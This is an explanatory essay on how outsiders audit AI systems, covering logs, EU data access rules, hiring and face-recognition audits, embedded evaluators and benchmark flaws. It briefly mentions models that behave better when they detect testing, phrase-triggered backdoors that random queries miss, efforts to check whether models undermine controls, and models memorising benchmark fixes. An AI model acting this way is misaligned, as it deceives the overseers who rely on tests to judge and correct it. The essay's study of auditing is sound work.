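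Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short period by default, and for longer where incidents are more likely or would be more serious. They report that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If someone discovers harm after the deletion date, the log may be gone, unless a court had already ordered the company to keep it.

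The design in *aiAuthZ* reduces the conflict by keeping sensitive contents encrypted and separate from the chain of hashes. When the retention period ends, the operator erases the contents but keeps the hashes, the decisions and their outcomes, so the chain still passes its check. An investigator could then confirm that the agent had permission to make the payment, but could no longer read the hidden line in the invoice.

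### When an accurate log does not settle the question

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that even an unaltered log may not establish the fact a court or regulator needs. Suppose a bank lets one agent read confidential papers about a takeover and another send messages to its traders. The log shows that the first agent read the papers and the second then sent a message. A regulator wants to know whether information from the papers reached the traders, but a list of actions alone doesn't show that.

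According to Janssen, the log would also need labels marking the papers as confidential and the traders as people who must not see them, and a record tracing the contents of the message back to their source. Janssen sees a similar gap in records of human oversight, since a log may show that an action went ahead but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it.

The argument is convincing for the sparse log that Janssen assumes, which records only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. An investigator who had the full text of the message could compare it with the takeover papers, and a court can also question witnesses. Janssen has planned an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer such questions from logs with different amounts of detail, but the July 2026 report has no results, so it is still unclear how often the missing labels and links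 would stop an investigator.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that a company make its claim precise before anyone opens the log. An auditor cannot use a log to determine whether an agent is "safe", but can test whether a person approved each email with an attachment before the agent sent it outside the firm in March. The company and the auditor would first agree which policy applies, which records count, who writes them and what would settle the claim. One unapproved email would then disprove the claim, but the auditor could confirm it only with evidence that the records cover every email.

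If a record that might have shown an approval is missing, Zhao and colleagues call the result undecidable and say the auditor should name the missing record. A court may also have to decide which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. In the SyRI case, what the judges could not verify counted against the state.

The people affected also need some way to use the log. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and found that 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and get a review, and that document was about AI design in general. The companies may have procedures they do not publish, but these are little help to someone who does not know where to complain. The plumber may not even know that an agent handled the invoice, let alone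 which log to ask for.

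## How do outside researchers get data on systems in use?

Outside researchers usually ask about patterns across many people rather than a single case. They might ask whether a video app favoured a candidate before an election, or how often a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice. To find out, they need either a large amount of the company's data or a way to observe the system from outside.

Social media companies used to share some data voluntarily through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. That access shrank when X, formerly Twitter, ended free API access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

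The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to data from "very large" platforms and search engines, those the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many of these services use AI to recommend, rank or remove material.

### Public data under Article 40(12)

Article 40(12) of the Act covers data that people can already see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and do not need to work at a university, so staff at a charity can qualify. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They may ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public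 health or children. The company must then give access without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible.

In practice the company still decides who meets the conditions. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that in the first year researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. It also tracks applications. According to notes on Snurblog, media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers report these results themselves, so the figures may not be typical.

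Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers about data access between March and May 2025. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that 27 of them had used a company's access programme. Two received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The regulator circulated the survey through research networks, so it probably reached people with a particular interest in access.

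### Non-public data under Article 40(4)

Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data that otherwise only the company can see. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples such as what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems.

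A national regulator, not the company, vets these applications. Applicants must meet the conditions for access to public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can apply in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. That is usually the Irish regulator, which in 2025 was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services.

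| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the application and send the company a formal "reasoned request", or reject it | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation if it disagrees | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
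| Finish mediation | Both | 40 working days |

If each step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts nearly eight months, and the regulator must also give the company time to supply the data. The regulator can refuse mediation, and makes the final decision if mediation fails. The company can go to court at any stage.

A company can ask for changes to a data request on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. Commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, but the regulator may respond to them by tightening the conditions of access, for example by requiring researchers to analyse the data inside a secure computing environment and leave them there.

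Researchers also need to know what to ask for. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues superficial in a September 2026 talk. Bruns (2026) summarised the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

### What happened to the first requests

Researchers in the Irish survey expected to file 448 applications within six months of the system opening. It opened in late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some of those 49 concerned AI features.

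On the day the portal opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven criteria.

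The team failed even to prove that they worked at universities, because they sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They also did not justify the data and time frames well enough or show that they could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and say they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. But two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so less experienced researchers may well struggle too. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

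*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May that nobody had yet obtained data by this route. Weller said in September that regulators had still not approved any application. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said that month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. But AlgorithmWatch itself says only that it made a request in the first week. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI Overview. Probably only Google can answer this fully.

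### Enforcement, and whether the law covers chatbots

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. It has opened cases against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that involve researchers' access to public data. AliExpress settled its case in June 2025 by making binding commitments, and in October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

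On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The three grounds were data access, misleading blue check marks and an inadequate public archive of adverts. On data access, the Commission found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping (copying web pages automatically), and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. The Commission has had little chance to enforce access to non-public data, because a company can refuse a request only after a regulator sends it one.

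One AI chatbot, ChatGPT, now falls under these rules. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to request data under Article 40 of the Act.

It is less clear what researchers can ask about. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers may be able to find out how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it responds to someone who tells it about an eating disorder.

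### Research without permission

Researchers who cannot get data from a company can collect it themselves. In the Irish survey, 47% of respondents said they had obtained platform data by scraping. The survey also found that 43% saw legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms as a barrier to applying for vetted access.

**Scraping.** In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma and colleagues studied three American websites where recruiters search for job candidates. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 cities and scraped data on about 855,000 candidates, whose gender they inferred from first names. Women ranked slightly lower than men with otherwise similar visible details. Separate controlled tests gave no sign that the sites used gender directly, so the gap may have come from other differences between men's and women's résumés.

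The researcher Christo Wilson and other academics sued the US government in 2016. They planned to test hiring sites with fake profiles and feared that breaking the sites' terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that their plans would not break that law. A website can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

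Researchers can set up test accounts for invented users and record how a system treats them. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group then ran 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The safeguards often failed in this test, but the figure doesn't measure how often real teenagers receive harmful answers, because the group's staff wrote the prompts to probe for them.

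In 2023 X sued the group over earlier reports on hate speech, which X said had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. The group had scraped posts from X for one of the reports. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending against even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a small organisation.

**Data donation.** Users can also agree to share what a service shows them. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch recruited 26 volunteers to follow certain professional Instagram creators and install a browser add-on that recorded the volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch then compared what the creators had posted with what Instagram showed the volunteers. Pictures of women in underwear or swimwear were 54% more likely than other posts to appear in the volunteers' feeds. The data came from real people's feeds, but 26 volunteers cannot represent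 all of Instagram's users.

The project later grew to about 1,500 volunteers. In 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke its terms and collected data about people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch shut the project down, saying it could not risk a lawsuit. Facebook denied threatening to sue. Its privacy objection had some basis, because a volunteer's feed contains other people's posts, but a researcher can reduce the problem by discarding names and private posts.

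**Audits by ordinary users.** People who use a system may notice faults that specialists would not think to test for. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) asked 17 people without technical training to examine Perspective, a Google program that scores how toxic online comments are. Each participant rated a small set of comments. Software then predicted how that person would rate many more and showed where Perspective would probably disagree. Participants found that it missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. The sample is too small to show how common these errors are, but the findings can help specialists decide what to test. Google offers Perspective for outside use, so the study carried little legal risk.

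### The proposal for a safe harbour

Someone who tests a chatbot's safeguards often has to break the company's terms, for example by trying to get instructions for a crime. The company may then suspend the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith research that followed published rules for reporting flaws. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

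The proposal borrows from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Companies worry that criminals would pose as researchers, because a test and an attack can look identical while they are happening. Careless researchers might also publish dangerous material or expose other users' data.

Longpre and colleagues propose protecting only people who follow the rules, so a company could still sue someone who stole data. Account suspensions are harder to handle because a company has to react before it knows who is behind an account. For these, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or that companies offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Advance approval seems safer for the most dangerous subjects, though it would favour academics over a user who finds a fault by accident.

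A safe harbour would mainly protect people who send questions to a system, which is the most limited form of access auditors use. It would not give them access to other people's conversations.

### When companies study their own users

Most of what outsiders know about chatbot use on a large scale comes from the companies, apart from chat logs that courts order them to hand over. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool of the same name that Anthropic used to analyse a million Claude conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. The tool then drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might therefore see that many people ask for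 help with web development, without reading anyone's chat.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Real conversations may be harder to sort. Anthropic has since used the method for its *Economic Index* (2025), which matches conversations to a US government list of work tasks. The company publishes the totals for each task but not the conversations.

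OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Its software removed personal details from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and AI models sorted the messages by topic and purpose. None of the researchers read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, and 4.2% concerned computer programming. In the first *Economic Index*, by contrast, 37% of Claude conversations involved computing and mathematical tasks. The companies counted different things and have different customers, so neither figure describes chatbot use in general.

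OpenAI compared its models' labels with labels from people on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Anyone can repeat that comparison, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the models made more mistakes on its private sample. OpenAI also left out users who said they were under 18, so the study cannot show how often teenagers get the kind of answers that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found.

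The companies also choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this uncomfortable number, but outsiders cannot examine the conversations to check what its software missed or how ChatGPT replied. From January 2027 a vetted researcher could try to request such data under Article 40(4). The Irish regulator would probably have to decide whether a designation based on search covers these conversations.

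## What can an audit establish?

In an audit, someone other than the people who run a system examines it against stated criteria. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic chose how to study their own chatbots' users, and outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. What auditors can conclude depends on how much they can see. How far others can rely on that conclusion also depends on who chose the auditors, who paid them and what they may publish.

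### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access, partly using terms from software testing.

| Access level | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | They can send inputs and see outputs | Measure error rates and search for inputs that cause failures |
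| Grey box | Some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Study how it processes an input, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside the box | Documents, training data, source code and the company's own test results | Check how the company built and tested the system, and trace faults to their causes |

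An auditor with only outside-the-box access could read every document and still be unable to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. With black-box access, an auditor can see how the actual system behaves, repeat a query as often as needed, and use the same method regardless of how the system works internally.

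Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 questions, picked at random from those people ask it, and gets no dangerous answers. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such questions would get a dangerous answer. A chatbot that receives a million questions a day could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The estimate holds only for questions like those in the sample. If someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a question contains a particular phrase, random questions will almost certainly miss it.

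Queries also don't show which part of a system produced an answer. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

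With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for failures. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. A model that refuses to discuss poisons may have learned about them anyway, and fine-tuning can reveal that knowledge.

Companies worry that white-box auditors could leak a model worth billions of dollars. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on a system that prevents them from copying the weights. In their comparison, auditors could still use every technique that full white-box access allows, except copying the weights. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problem after a week of queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after studying the weights and training data.

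### Gender Shades: an audit by queries alone

One of the best-known AI audits required only black-box access. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. Widely used photo collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, so a program tested on them could do badly on dark-skinned faces and still score well overall.

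Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each person's sex, and their skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology, and sent the photographs to the three programs in spring 2017. All three did worst on darker-skinned women.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the first study had named the companies. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

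| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

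*The figures are error rates.*

All three named companies had released better programs, while Amazon and Kairos still had error rates like those of the 2017 programs. This suggests that the publicity worked, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of faces the researchers had used, so some of their progress may not have carried over to other photographs.

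The second test also checked the companies' claims about their own systems. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of faces, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what police used its software for. The audit did not measure matching errors, but it gave Amazon's customers a reason to ask for those error rates by skin type.

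The queries could not show why the programs failed. Unrepresentative training photographs were a likely cause, but confirming that would have required outside-the-box access.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions must get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software beforehand.

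The auditor calculates how often the hiring tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose it selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 70 of 200 women (35%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or show whether the tool picks good workers.

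In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits, and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software, because the city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else or lets it overrule a human decision. Employers judge this for themselves and don't have to publish their reasons. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether these employers are complying with the law.

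The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could investigate, but it relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. Candidates can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three quarters of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

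### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool's seller. But an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to please the employer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much it can matter that companies hire their own auditors. Gujarat required polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, while the other plants went on hiring their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

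In the changed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had reported honestly.

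Auditors in the changed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the central fund paid them, so hiring more honest people does not explain the difference. Plants in the changed system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment as policy in 2015.

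The lesson from Gujarat applies best to audits that produce a number someone else can check. New York could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have a second auditor recalculate some impact ratios from the same data. These measures would be harder to apply to the most advanced AI models. Gujarat had many interchangeable auditors and a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas few groups have the skills to examine these models, and two competent groups may disagree about how to measure a danger.

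The experiment also changed several things at once, so it does not show how well central payment would work without the repeat measurements. The regulator could close a plant that polluted too much, so honest readings gave owners a reason to clean up. By contrast, New York's fines start at no more than $500 and rise to at most $1,500 per violation, although each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

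### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders who tested a leading AI company's model usually got the final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies use models internally long before releasing them. Much of the risk depends on how well staff monitor the models, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo notes that the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face occurred well before the final version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated that incident in July and August 2026.

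In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. In October it announced that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

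In August, METR began studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records that querying Claude would not have revealed. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

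OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce published its terms in detail, so they can be compared with those of METR's first assessment at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
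|---|---|---|
| Question | How much is AI speeding up the company's research? | How well do the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
| Length | August 12 to October 29 | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and about 15 staff interviews | A few models, at least one of them for internal use only, plus selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety documents |
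| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |

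*Sources: METR, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.*

The other three assessors at OpenAI have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

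Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but he thinks none of this amounts to what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

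The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because examining early internal use is one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside a company. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but the public would not see the findings covered by the ban.

### What the companies want to keep private

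Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators based at one company from working at another at the same time.

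Anthropic also cites the risk of misuse, and says METR's access lets the public learn reasoned conclusions without seeing sensitive details. Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic cannot block a METR report. It can require METR to cut only material in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. Syzov adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

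METR worked under broader terms for the report it published in November, perhaps because the work began before the announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The concern is fair, but without much of what the company removed, readers cannot check a conclusion about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. One of Reuters's sources said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

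Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A second evaluator with the same access could check a heavily redacted report without making the secrets public, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

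Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be the first evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

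METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

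These were real criticisms, and METR made them while it depended on Anthropic for access. They do not show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. METR takes no fee, which removes one of the incentives in the Gujarat experiment, but Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

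A company can also decline an examination altogether. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Illinois will remove some of that choice. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits start in 2028. A legal duty to be audited does not by itself change an auditor's incentives, and the Gujarat plants were under such a duty when their auditors reported false readings.

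Auditors also need something definite to check. They can establish whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, or whether its monitoring covers every model in internal use. It is harder to audit whether humans could lose control of a model, because researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" it is premature. A company can report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass them. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards, which is hard while companies redact the most informative parts.

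## What do benchmarks and red teaming tell people outside the lab?

Few outsiders will ever examine a model on the terms METR has at Anthropic. Most learn about models from published test results, such as a score of 80% on a coding test or a report that testers persuaded a model to help with a crime. The coding score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The report comes from red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system behave badly.

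### From coding skill to a score

Researchers can measure coding skill only indirectly. They have to decide what counts as coding skill, choose tasks that need it and set a rule for scoring the answers. Somebody then uses the score to make a claim about the model. A mistake at any of these steps can make the claim wrong.

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quality | Coding skill means fixing faults in existing software | Readers assume it includes designing new software |
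| Choose the tasks | 500 faults that programmers have already fixed in public projects | The model saw the fixes during training |
| Score the answers | A fix counts if it passes a set of automatic checks | The checks reject a good fix or accept half of one |
| Make a claim | "This model can do 80% of a programmer's work" | Programmers also talk to customers and decide what to build |

"Construct validity" is how well a score supports claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most defined the quality they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% came with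 error estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether one model's higher score was due to chance.

These percentages are approximate because they rest on reviewers' judgement, and pairs who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, to show how to judge a benchmark. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths but weaker evidence for claims about "logical reasoning". Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some of the original ones were in their training data. When a benchmark borrows questions from a human exam that bans calculators, the numbers are easy to work with, so a good score does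 not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, developers commonly reported their models' coding skill using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from 12 public software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the fault, which it has to fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had removed unfair problems from an older version.

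In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59% of the problems. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but its description never mentioned that name, so correct fixes that used another name failed. Another problem's description specified one repair, but its tests checked for three.

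The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better programming could raise it only slightly.

But some models were solving problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of these included a setting that the hidden checks required but the problem description did not, and the later software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some official fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

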